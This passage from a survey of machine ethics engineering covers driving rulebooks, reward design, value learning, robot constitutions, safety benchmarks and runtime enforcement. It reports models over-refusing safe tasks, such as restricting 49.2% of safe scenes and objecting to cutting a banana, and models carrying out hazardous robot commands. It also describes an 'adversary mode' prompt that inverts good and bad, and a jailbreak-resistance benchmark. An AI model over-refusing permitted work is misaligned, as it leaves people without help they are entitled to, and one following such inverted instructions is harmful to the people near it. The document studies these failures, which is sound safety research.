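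One remedy is to add a rule against being blocked, as Censi and colleagues do in a similar example. If this rule ranks below clearance but above the rule against crossing the line, the car behind the van crosses. The designers then have to define "blocked". A car in a queue at a red light is also behind a stationary vehicle, and a careless definition would make it cross the line to overtake the queue. The rule's rank matters too. Censi and colleagues rank it above clearance, so if their car could not leave its lane, it would squeeze past the obstacle rather than stop.

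The right order may also depend on where the car is. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of simulated tests for automated driving, sorts its rules into four groups: safety, compliance with the road layout, predictability to other road users, and passenger comfort. If one group outranks another, every rule in it outranks every rule in the other. The researchers reorder the groups for different driving contexts and describe their published orders only as baselines. Changing the order could avoid some of the absurd results of a fixed one, but the car then has to recognise which context it is in. If it mistakes a school street for an ordinary one, it will apply the wrong priorities even if the controller works as designed.

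### Which collision to choose

nuTonomy's most striking test concerns a collision that the car cannot avoid. The developers made the planning software of a Renault Zoe believe that two vehicles had suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop.

When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and had a faster collision with the vehicle driving on the wrong side of the road, but was not at fault.

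A good argument for the second rulebook is that the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and should not be hit to make someone else's crash less severe. But the rule also protects the manufacturer from liability. Readers can see from the rulebook that fault outranks speed of impact, but not why the company chose that order.

Censi and colleagues conclude that engineers should not make such choices. They argue that national or global regulations should set the priorities for safety and liability after an informed public debate, and that only the top priority, protecting human life, is not open to discussion. The number of rules makes this harder. The company's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area of operation. The researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm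 animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. A public debate could plausibly settle the order of the groups, but it is unlikely to settle how to measure violations of each of the 200 rules, and the van example shows how much depends on such details.

### Finding the best path

A designer can easily rank three options by hand, but a real car can combine steering and braking in endless ways. Software therefore has to search for the best path, and how it searches can affect which value the car compromises.

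Xiao and colleagues' controller first looks for a path that obeys every rule. It uses control barrier functions to turn each rule into a limit on the steering and braking commands at each moment, which keeps the car from drifting into a violation. If no commands satisfy all the limits, the software relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and searches again for a path that breaks those rules as little as possible. It moves up the ranking until it finds a path. In their first scenario, the car could not keep the required distance from both a moving vehicle and a parked one. The software relaxed the minimum speed rule, and because the required distances shrink at lower speeds, the slower car obeyed all the other rules.

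Each step of the calculation usually takes less than a hundredth of a second, but the software may have to try every combination of groups. Three groups give 8 combinations. nuTonomy estimates a dozen groups for a full set of traffic rules, which would give 4,096.

The same software can judge a path that someone else has proposed, failing it if the software can find a better one. In the second scenario, a hand-drawn path went slightly too close to a pedestrian. The software failed it after finding a path that left the lane and broke the minimum speed but kept clear of people. Verdicts from this pass-or-fail test are easy to explain and reproduce, but the test is very strict. A path fails even if the alternative is only slightly better, so the researchers suggest adding a "provisional pass". Their own preferred path around the parked vehicle would fail the pass-or-fail test, since stopping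 behind the vehicle ranks higher.

Another common approach optimises the rules one at a time. It finds the path that best satisfies the top rule, then adjusts that path to better satisfy the second rule without doing worse on the first, and so on. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is short-sighted. The software improves a path through small changes, so a choice it makes for the top rule, such as braking, can leave it unable to reach a better path.

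They propose keeping all the rules in a single weighted score and gradually reducing the weights of the less important ones:

score = *r*₀ + *w*₁(*k*) × *r*₁ + *w*₂(*k*) × *r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the violation of the top rule, *r*₁ the violation of the next, and *k* the number of rounds of calculation so far. Every weight *w* shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, and the weights of lower rules shrink faster. The score eventually ranks any two paths in the same order as strict priorities would. No fixed set of weights can do this for all paths, because a large gain on a lower rule may still outweigh a tiny loss on a higher one for some pair of paths.

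The weights have to shrink slowly. In a small mathematical test, two valleys satisfied the top rule equally well, and the second rule favoured one of them. Penlington and colleagues started the search from 10,000 random points. With rapidly shrinking weights, the search reached the best point from 2.5% of them, with a slower schedule from 73.5%, and with the slowest from all of them. They prove only that the method approaches points where small changes no longer improve the top rule, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best path in general.

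A simulation then compared the two approaches using recorded traffic from Waymo, an automated-vehicle company. The five rules, in order, covered collisions, staying on the correct carriageway, the speed limit, arriving on time, and keeping to the lane. The approaches tied in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios, and the new method had lower average violations of every rule. The older approach did badly in a few cases, including two in which the car left the road and stopped.

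The researchers also built 15 versions of a scenario in which a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. The older approach waited behind the vehicle every time, even though the rulebook ranked arriving on time above keeping to the lane. The new method changed lanes in 14 versions and did better by the rulebook in 13. A car can therefore get stuck because of how its software searches, even when changing lanes would fit its priorities better.

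In these results, the new method does less well on safety. In the traffic jam, its average violation of the collision rule was 0.0038, compared with 0.000056 for the car that waited, and in one version the other vehicle pushed its car onto the shoulder. Such cases are hard to interpret because the recorded vehicles could not react to the car. The new method also does not achieve strict priority in practice. The published schedule stops after 480 steps, when each rule counts only about 2.2 times as much as the one below it, so the car is still using a weighted objective that allows some trades between ranks.

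### The hidden pedestrian at Stanford

The comparisons so far assume that the outcome of each option is certain. On real roads it rarely is, which makes strict priorities harder to use. If the controller ranks options first by expected harm to people, it will reject an option that raises the chance of a collision by one in a billion, however long a delay the alternative causes. Driving always carries some risk, so the safest choice might be never to set off. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to adapt rulebooks to risk.

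Researchers at Stanford University used a weighted objective to handle an uncertain case in which a large vehicle beside a crosswalk may be hiding someone who is crossing. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a car approaching the crosswalk on a road modelled on one at Stanford. The only choice was how much to slow the car.

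Thornton treated the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model for choosing a sequence of actions when some of the facts are hidden. The car keeps a belief state, a set of probabilities for each possible situation, including whether someone is crossing. It starts with equal probabilities for a crossing pedestrian and an empty crosswalk. After each action, it updates the probabilities using the output of a pedestrian detector and how much of the road its laser scanner cannot see. It then picks the speed with the highest expected total reward.

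The rewards determine which risks the car takes. Thornton's paper does not link them to stakeholders' values, but a paper a few months later on the same crosswalk problem discussed those values. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) argued that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility, and that the public will probably judge automated cars by similar values. The rewards in the first paper roughly match these values as follows.

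| Event | Reward | Closest value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the end of the path | +100 | Mobility |
| Failing to yield to someone who is crossing | −50 | Safety and legality |
| Driving faster than 6 m/s when the car cannot see anyone crossing | −5 | Safety |

A controller's rewards can add up to favor behavior that its designers meant to penalize. Suppose a car earns 100 points for finishing its trip and loses 50 for each time step in which it fails to yield, with no discount for later rewards. A car that drives on for one step while someone is crossing and then finishes its trip earns 50 points, while a car that stays put earns nothing. If driving past the person takes three steps, the total is −50, and staying put is better. The moral weight of a pedestrian's right of way therefore depends partly on the length of a time step, which an engineer might change merely to make the software run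 faster.

The rewards also contain no separate penalty for hitting someone. Thornton describes the speeding penalty as orders of magnitude smaller than the collision penalty, but the largest penalty listed, for failing to yield, is only ten times the speeding penalty. If the car estimates a 10% chance that someone is crossing, the expected penalty for driving on is 5 points, the same as for speeding.

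In the simulation, the car was too cautious. When a pedestrian was hidden behind the stopped vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and crept forward until it was too close to the vehicle to steer around it. The steering software planned less far ahead at low speeds, so it couldn't find a way past. A simpler controller, which slowed down in proportion to the hidden area, sped up again too soon and narrowly missed the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was in plain view, Thornton's car barely got around the stopped vehicle and then stopped at the crosswalk.

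A weighted objective can also leave a car stuck. Changing the rewards might not have helped, because part of the problem was how the steering software planned. The model treated a pedestrian on the crosswalk as stationary, so the software had little basis for predicting that waiting would clear the way. It also treated the car as having complete information at the next step. This simplification kept the calculation manageable, but it gave no value to moving somewhere with a better view, which is what a careful human driver would do.

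Thornton, Lewis and colleagues presented their controller as a first iteration of value sensitive design and tested it in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two iterations, both tested on a vehicle. Repeating the design work makes sense because nobody could have predicted from the three rewards alone that the car would get stuck. Tests on a closed course can reveal that kind of fault but not whether pedestrians would accept the balance of risk.

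The thesis also covers a problem much like that of the invented van, in which a real car has to pass an obstruction on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. It compares duty-based ethics to mathematical rules and consequentialism to costs, and draws on virtue ethics to help set the weights for following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic law. The comparison is helpful but loose, because a rulebook that ranks collision energy first has strict priorities but is still entirely consequentialist.

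Other engineers did not use rewards. *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019) tests a crosswalk controller in a simulator built partly for comparison with Thornton's method. The controller switches between modes such as driving, braking and speeding up. In the speeding-up mode, the car accelerates to leave the crosswalk area while a pedestrian is still crossing. Anyone who objects to this behaviour can find it in the design, whereas the behaviour that results from rewards of +100, −50 and −5 appears only when someone runs the software.

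### Everyday weights and trolley problems

Public debate about the ethics of automated cars has often focused on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that this focus is a distraction, and that the choice of objectives and rewards matters more morally.

Roff points out that the person in the trolley problem makes one decision and knows exactly what will follow, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions based on probabilities, as in the Stanford study. If the car learns from rewards, its designers would have to train it on many versions of the dilemma and tell it each time which action was right. But people disagree about the right action, and "unless one already knows the right answer, the math cannot help". Meanwhile, engineers have to decide how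 to trade off ordinary objectives, such as comfort and saving energy, and even their choice of mathematical method favours some behaviours over others.

The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends the trolley problem as a way to test assumptions, such as whether the number of people killed matters. He adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to think and so bear more responsibility for the result. Censi and colleagues likewise think a car may have to solve trolley problems in a split second. Their collision test weakens part of Roff's case, because the car's choice followed from a general ranking, without any training on dilemmas. The deeper objection remains, because someone still had to decide that fault should outrank speed of impact.

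Roff's argument about what deserves public attention is stronger. Unavoidable collisions are rare, but cars pass stopped vans every day. If a fleet of 10,000 cars used the second set of weights from the van example, and each car met one such van a day, the fleet would pass too close 3.65 million times a year. Most of these passes would do no harm, and none would look like a moral dilemma, but together they would probably injure more people than the rare collisions in which a car has to choose whom to hit.

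Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Roff estimates that if everyone in the United States used self-driving vehicles, there would be at least 12,000 fewer deaths a year, because more than 40% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, drugs, distraction or fatigue. The estimate assumes that the cars would not cause new crashes. If it is even partly right, a car that waits behind every van could lead to more deaths by discouraging people from using it, and a designer who gives delay a very low weight for the sake of safety may be making the wrong trade-off.

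## Learning values from behaviour and from written principles

Thornton and the nuTonomy developers chose their weights and priorities by hand. Designers can also have software infer an objective from what people do or choose, or give a robot's language model written principles to apply. With either approach, designers do not have to put a number on every trade-off, but it is harder to predict how the machine will act.

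### Inferring an objective

In an invented example, a robot in a care home hands residents mugs of tea. A carer demonstrates by guiding its arm, and the software assumes that the carer is keeping this cost as low as possible:

cost = seconds taken + *w* × centimetres too close

"Too close" measures how far the mug enters a 30 cm zone around the resident's face, and *w* is unknown. In ordinary reinforcement learning, software searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and searches for rewards that would make it the best choice.

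| Movement | Seconds | Centimetres too close | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 4 | 10 | 4 + 10*w* |
| Medium | 6 | 4 | 6 + 4*w* |
| Slow | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Suppose the carer demonstrates the medium movement. It has a lower cost than the quick one only if *w* is above 0.33, and a lower cost than the slow one only if *w* is below 0.75, so *w* must lie between these values.

Pairwise choices can narrow the range. The robot shows a resident one movement that takes 5 seconds and comes 6 cm too close, and another that takes 7 seconds and comes 2 cm too close. Their costs are equal when *w* is 0.5, so a resident who prefers the second probably has a *w* above 0.5. "Probably" matters because people are inconsistent. A common model therefore gives each choice a probability:

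chance of choosing the second = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(cost of first − cost of second))

If *w* is 0.6, the costs are 8.6 and 8.2, and the resident would be expected to choose the second movement about 60% of the time. The software looks for the *w* that makes all the recorded choices most likely. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents learning from demonstrations as a response to the risk that designers specify values wrongly.

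### Habit is not endorsement

Every *w* between 0.33 and 0.75 explains the carer's demonstration equally well. So does an objective that gives every movement the same score, because every movement is then optimal. Asking more questions can narrow the range of *w*, but it can't reveal a concern that the formula leaves out. The carer may slow down near the face to avoid startling the resident, to avoid spilling hot tea, or because of a sore shoulder. All three reasons produce the same movement when the mug is full, but not when it is empty. A robot whose objective covers only spills will rush an empty mug towards a resident who startles easily.

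Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and that people often accept short-term compromises and return to their values later. Suppose the care home is short of staff and the carer uses the quick movement for a month. The software will infer a *w* below 0.33, as if closeness hardly mattered. Because this estimate reflects the staff shortage rather than the carer's values, the robot will keep rushing after the home hires more carers. Further demonstrations from the same month would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

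The demonstrator may also be the wrong person to learn from, since the carer guides the arm but the resident is the one it brings hot tea towards. Asking residents to choose between videos avoids this problem, though a video is less alarming than a real mug. Also asking for their reasons would help to distinguish what they are used to from what they endorse. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) uses rankings of values that other researchers estimated from people's survey choices and the motivations they gave.

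Some methods learn constraints separately from the robot's task. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) describes software by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns constraints from demonstrations of desired behaviour, separately learns how to earn the most reward, and then combines the two policies. Learning them separately makes the constraints easier to inspect, but whether they are ethical still depends on the demonstrators.

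### From individuals to a group

Liscio and colleagues divide "value inference" into three steps. Value identification finds the values that matter in a setting, value system estimation estimates how each person ranks them, and value system aggregation combines the rankings. In the care home, the first step might identify safety, independence and personal space. The second would estimate each resident's ranking of these values, and the third would combine the residents' rankings into a single ranking for the robot.

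Lera-Leri and colleagues treat the third step as a calculation with an adjustable ethical principle. Applied to a single weight, their approach amounts to finding the number *x* that minimises

|*x* − *w*₁|^*p* + |*x* − *w*₂|^*p* + …,

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on are the individual weights. Setting *p* to 1 minimises the total disagreement, which they treat as utilitarian. As *p* grows towards infinity, the largest disagreement comes to decide the result, which they treat as egalitarian.

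Suppose five residents have weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2. With *p* = 1 the answer is 0.5, and the robot uses the medium movement, which suits everyone except the fifth resident. With *p* at infinity the answer is 1.2, and the robot uses the slow movement, which suits only the fifth. Choosing *p* is the same decision as choosing between the average and the largest shortfall in the heating controller. No way of combining rankings meets every reasonable standard of fairness.

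Some systems don't need to apply the same values to everyone. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates separate value systems for different groups. A robot that recognises residents could hand each one a mug in the way they prefer, whereas the residents of 24 flats with one boiler have to accept a compromise.

The same paper points out that value inference does not include learning how well a particular decision serves a value. Two residents may both rank independence first, yet one wants the mug placed in their hand and the other wants it left on the table. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of two people who could rank their values identically but disagree about a polluting factory, which one defends because it brings the community jobs and the other opposes because it harms the community. *Learning the Value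 Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) argues that researchers often overlook this need to establish what a value means in a specific setting.

### How large an ethical reward must be

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues start from a later point, where someone has already defined harm and ranked avoiding it above the robot's task. They then calculate how heavily harm must count. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) explains their method, called ethical embedding. The robot has one reward for its individual objective and another for acting ethically, and the software adds them together:

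total reward = individual reward + *w* × ethical reward

The aim is to find the smallest *w* for which every policy that maximises the total also achieves the best possible ethical result. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation.)

Suppose a hospital delivery robot can take a short route, which forces a patient on crutches out of its way, or a longer one that harms nobody. The short route earns 10, the longer one earns 7, and the harm has an ethical reward of −1, which is multiplied by a weight *w*. The totals are 10 − *w* and 7, so the harmless route has the higher total if *w* is greater than 3. At exactly 3 the routes tie, and a robot that took the harmful one would still be maximising its reward, so the designers need a weight slightly above 3.

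In general, the weight must exceed the extra reward from the harmful option divided by the extra harm it is expected to cause.

| Harmful option earns | Harmless option earns | Expected harm | Weight must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 14 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 (robot waits) | 1 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.1 (a 10% chance) | 30 |

This is better than choosing −50 without knowing whether it is enough. No fixed weights can reproduce strict priorities for all possible paths, but ethical embedding needs to do so only within one model of the robot's surroundings. Its guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of that model. If the hospital opens a door that raises the short route's reward to 14, a robot with a weight of 3.01 will force the patient aside.

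The method also shares a drawback of strict priorities, because the robot will give up any amount of useful work to avoid the slightest expected harm. The guarantee applies only once the robot has learned a good enough policy, so it doesn't prevent harm while the robot is learning by trial and error. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* notes that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also assume that the values form a complete order and that the robot's individual objective never comes first. The second assumption is easy to accept, but the residents, or a worker and a manager, may be unable to agree on a complete order.

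### Robot constitutions

All these methods need someone to choose what the software measures, and nobody will have measured the danger of putting a phone in a bowl of water. A large language model can often recognise this kind of hazard from its general training. Companies now plan robots' actions with models that accept both text and images, so designers can write principles in ordinary language.

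In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call a set of such principles a robot constitution. Designers add it to the start of the model's prompt, which requires no retraining. The Google DeepMind researchers generated many of their constitutions from photographs taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to suggest a dangerous addition to a scene, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator to add it to the image. They then used Gemini to write contexts, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules against the bad instructions. Context matters because picking up a chainsaw may be appropriate for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

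The software can also amend the rules. It generates a case in which a rule gives a bad result, adds a qualification, and repeats. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids robots from injuring humans, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version refers to minimising harm. The process resembles adding defeaters to a SLEEC rule, except that a language model proposes them. The researchers want people to review and edit the result before anyone uses it.

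To compare constitutions, they built the ASIMOV benchmark from altered photographs, injury reports from about 100 US hospitals, and ethical dilemmas. Its validation set has 2,273 actions and instructions, such as leaving a freshly mopped school hallway without warning signs. People labelled 1,140 of these as desirable or undesirable, and a model's score is how often its answers match their labels.

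The researchers tried 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro in two modes. In "adversary" mode, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution.

| Constitution | Characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules based on science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
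| 128 rules based on photographs, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% averages the two modes, and most of the gain comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the constitution with the highest average score did only about 4 points better than no constitution. That comparison is also uneven, because without a constitution the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than whether it broke a rule. The "Do no harm" constitution scored 86.3% in normal mode, so the model's training probably accounts for most of its good answers there.

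Long constitutions are more useful when an attacker has corrupted the model's judgement. A rule against leaving a fenced area still works even if the model has confused good and bad, while "do no harm" may not. But adding text does not always help. Ten rounds of amendments reduced the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The benchmark consists of questions about text and images, so a high score does not show that a robot will act safely. The researchers also tried a constitution in live video calls, where the model checked instructions against what a user's camera showed. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana, which it classed as fragile, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. One generated rule told the robot to "avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". The researchers note that this rule would severely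 limit a robot's independence, but that a healthcare facility might want it.

### Later benchmarks and tests on physical robots

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which adds videos and limits specific to a robot's body. The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average, but did worse on videos. They had particular trouble with limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg". When asked to point only to objects that met the limits, they violated the limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Further training on 200 examples gave one of Google's robotics models a lower violation rate than any of the leading models, so some of these failures can be reduced with fairly little training data.

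In July 2026 Google DeepMind released another benchmark with Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and leaves the movements to other software. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, calls the benchmark ASIMOV-Agentic. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, say the benchmark tests whether a model enforces safety constraints, monitors its surroundings and asks people for clarification. They also report that ER 2 stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear. The model's timing is less reassuring, with an average error of 0.96 seconds when it had to identify the moment of an event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

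A third benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, followed in November and tests whether robots resist dangerous requests disguised as routine tasks. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), Google DeepMind reported 99.5% resistance for its Gemini 4 Argon model but did not identify that figure as a score on the new benchmark. The company also reported 96% success in a pilot with Mercedes-Benz, in which a humanoid robot picked and packed parts, but that figure measures completed work, not safety.

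Two independent tests on physical robots gave worse results. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve asked three AI systems to carry out five hazardous tasks with real robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. Refusals are an incomplete measure, since a robot can also avoid harm by failing at the task.

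Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, counted harm directly using RoboRisk, a benchmark with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot arm. Dangerous near misses count as harm. In one task, a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to put a dumbbell in it. In another, the robot moves a pan that is being heated onto a wooden board, and the user then asks the robot to put the pan in their hands. Six leading models had harm rates from 9.06% to 76.92%. One model dropped a phone into water, and another carried a cup of milk over a power strip.

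Some models made the opposite mistake on the physical robot and were too cautious around people, although they handled similar scenes in simulation. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same excessive caution on a larger scale, using 1,632 decisions about computer-generated scenes. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, never accepted a harmful request, but it unnecessarily restricted 49.2% of the safe tasks shown in single images. Only 56.1% of its single-image decisions were right in every respect. A care robot that behaved this way would not be much use for everyday tasks such as making tea.

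### Coverage, proof and fixed limits

Written principles cover far more situations than rules with listed triggers. ALMI's rules do not mention phones, bowls of water or cats; the principle "avoid harming living things" covers the cat even though nobody foresaw it. But it also covers the egg, so people can read a whole constitution and still not know which cases the model will apply its principles to.

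The larger loss is the ability to prove how a system will behave. A model checker found the sequence of events that made ALMI a minute late in calling for help. Nobody can check a constitution in the same way, because its effect depends on how a language model interprets it. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may conflict, and leave detecting such conflicts to future work. They value constitutions partly because people can read and edit them, although the highest-scoring one is as long as a short novel.

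Engineers judge conventional safety equipment by how often it fails dangerously. ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours at its second-strictest level. An error rate on deliberately difficult benchmark questions can't be converted into failures per hour, but models that get more than a tenth of the answers wrong are not ready to be a robot's only safeguard.

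Fixed limits on force, speed and distance can meet such standards, but they miss hazards that depend on meaning. Zhu and colleagues point out that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put an electronic device in water. Several designs therefore combine fixed limits with semantic safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes separate semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. The company's 2024 AutoRT system gave a language model a handwritten constitution and also stopped a robot automatically if the force on its joints passed a threshold.

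Sermanet and colleagues propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every command against the constitution before it reached the robot's body, but they have not built the whole system. Zhu and colleagues tested a working safeguard based on a similar idea, called LEASH. It checks the user's request and each proposed action, and has a third check for steps that are hard to undo, such as pouring or opening the gripper. At each check, a fast model gives a safety score based on camera images and a written policy, and the software blocks anything that does not score above a threshold. The researchers needed a fast model because an ordinary language model took about 20 seconds per check, and a task required ten or more checks.

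With LEASH, four of the six models caused no harm on the physical robot. This is promising, but a robot with a 20% chance of causing harm in each task would get through 13 tasks without causing any about 5% of the time. The threshold is fixed, but the score comes from another model's judgement, so LEASH does not provide the kind of proof that a speed limit can. Zhu and colleagues also cite work on guardrails written in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order and timing of events. Software can check these guardrails more rigorously.

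For the robot that serves tea, engineers could prove that the arm never exceeds a set speed within 30 cm of a resident's face, provided the distance sensor works, but not that the robot would refuse to hand scalding tea to someone too confused to hold it. The sensor should also be independent of the language model, like the laser scanner at the Bolzano assembly station, which detects a worker's legs without interpreting what the worker is doing. If one model both plans the handover and detects the resident, a single perception error can make both the principle and the speed limit fail.

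## Enforcing values while the system runs and handing over to people

The tea-serving robot's speed limit and the LEASH safeguard are both forms of runtime enforcement, in which software monitors a system as it operates and changes its actions when they would break a rule. Designers need it because the checks they make beforehand cover only a model of the machine and its surroundings. Some designs also hand the decision to a person when the software has no good option, which helps only if that person has enough time and information to decide.

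### An ethical controller for trains and factories

Trentesaux and Karnouskos describe several early designs for this kind of software. Arkin and colleagues (2012) combined an "ethical governor", which keeps a robot within fixed social norms, with an "ethical adapter", which changes the robot's behaviour in response to the consequences of its actions. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) added a software layer that simulates a robot's possible actions and allows only the ethical ones. Dennis and Fisher (2018) proposed a governor with a separate module for each concern, such as safety, privacy or dignity.

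Trentesaux and Karnouskos use both rules and simulations in their "ethical controller" for industrial systems. Rules make a decision easier to explain after an accident, but nobody can write a rule for every situation. Simulations can handle situations that no rule anticipated, though someone still has to decide which consequences count and how far ahead to look.

The controller classifies each combination of event and system state, such as a fire alarm while a train is in a tunnel. It then follows one of three strategies.

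| Situation | Strategy |
|---|---|
| Known, with no ethical risk | Apply ordinary safety limits, such as a cap on speed |
| Known, with an ethical risk | Apply rules written in advance; if they leave several options or none, simulate the possible actions and pick the best |
| Unknown | Simulate a set of default responses and pick the best |

The simulations run on a digital twin, a software model of the machine that uses live data from its sensors. Whenever the controller relies on a simulation, it records how it reached its decision. Investigators can use the record to work out who was responsible, and designers can use it to write a rule for the new situation and add that rule to every machine in a fleet.

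Trentesaux and Karnouskos first examine the railway rule "emergency stop in case of fire", which doesn't specify where the train should stop. They wrote three versions of the rule and simulated a fire on a driverless train carrying 90 passengers through a tunnel. In their factory example, two fires start at once, but the designers had planned for only one. The controller has no rule for this, so it compares four default responses for the 37 workers.

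| Response | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Train: stop immediately | 63 | 27 |
| **Train: stop at the end of the tunnel** | **84** | **6** |
| Train: stop 300 m after the tunnel | 83 | 7 |
| Factory: sound the alarm and open all doors | 28 | 9 |
| **Factory: sound the alarm and send everyone to the west exit** | **32** | **5** |
| Factory: sound the alarm and send everyone to the east exit | 12 | 25 |
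| Factory: sound the alarm and send everyone to the north exit | 21 | 16 |

Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn against taking these numbers literally, because their models of fire and crowds are very simple. A simulated person dies if the temperature around them passes a threshold and is otherwise unharmed, so smoke kills nobody, although the danger of choking is one of the main reasons not to stop in a tunnel. A difference of one casualty between the two later stops is also much too small to determine where a real train should stop. The example does show that a designer who writes "stop immediately" has made a choice with consequences, even if they did not compare it with other options.

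The factory simulation also assumes that every worker follows the advice. The researchers consider the goal uncontroversial because everyone agrees that fewer people should die. But the totals don't show whether any of the five people who died on the way to the west exit would have survived if they had gone to the nearest door. If so, the controller sacrificed them to save others, and many people would want a say in that. A system that tracks each worker's location could also send workers to different exits, which might save more people than any of the four options.

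The strategy for unknown situations still depends on the designers' foresight. They did not expect two fires, but they had written default responses for fires and built a digital twin that could simulate them. If poisonous gas leaked instead, the same simulation could send workers into it. Trentesaux and Karnouskos acknowledge that the controller has to track workers, which reduces their privacy, and that one faulty sensor could make the advice worse than no advice.

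### SLEEC rules on a working robot

De Sanctis and colleagues came closer to working software in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*. Their SLEEC@run.time applies SLEEC rules, with their "unless" exceptions, while a robot operates. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that helps patients with diabetes follow an exercise programme and a strict diet. Each patient wears a smartwatch that sends the robot data such as heart rate and glucose trends.

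The software repeats four steps:

1. **Monitor.** It collects data from the robot's sensors and turns them into the conditions that the rules use. For instance, a room at 26 °C or above counts as too warm.
2. **Analyse.** It checks which rules apply and whether any exceptions do.
3. **Plan.** It works out what the rules require, such as alerting a nurse.
4. **Execute.** It translates this into tasks for the robot, which take priority over anything the robot had already planned.

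The rules are stored separately from the robot's main program, so engineers can add or remove one while the robot is running. This would also let them adapt the rules to individual patients.

The researchers wrote nine rules. One covers a patient who has stopped exercising. The robot normally shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already done so, it asks on its screen how they want to continue. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

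To test the software, the researchers generated 750 cases with random conditions and worked out in advance what the rules required in each. The software gave the expected answer every time. It added a delay of 76.1 milliseconds on average and 104 milliseconds at most. This is negligible for a robot that reminds people to eat, but a car at 120 km/h travels about 3.5 metres in 104 milliseconds.

The researchers also ran 5,500 cases on 110 artificial sets of rules. Each rule was made up of clauses, which are either basic rules or exceptions. The largest set had 60 rules with 20 clauses each, or 1,200 clauses in total. Evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but real sets of rules are much smaller. For artificial sets about the size of a published set of 39 rules for a car, evaluation took an average of 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

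The perfect score on the 750 cases shows that the software applies the rules correctly once it receives the information that a patient is in pain. A test program supplied such conditions directly, so the cases did not test whether a robot can distinguish a patient in pain from one who is resting. The researchers also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not enforce the minute's rest.

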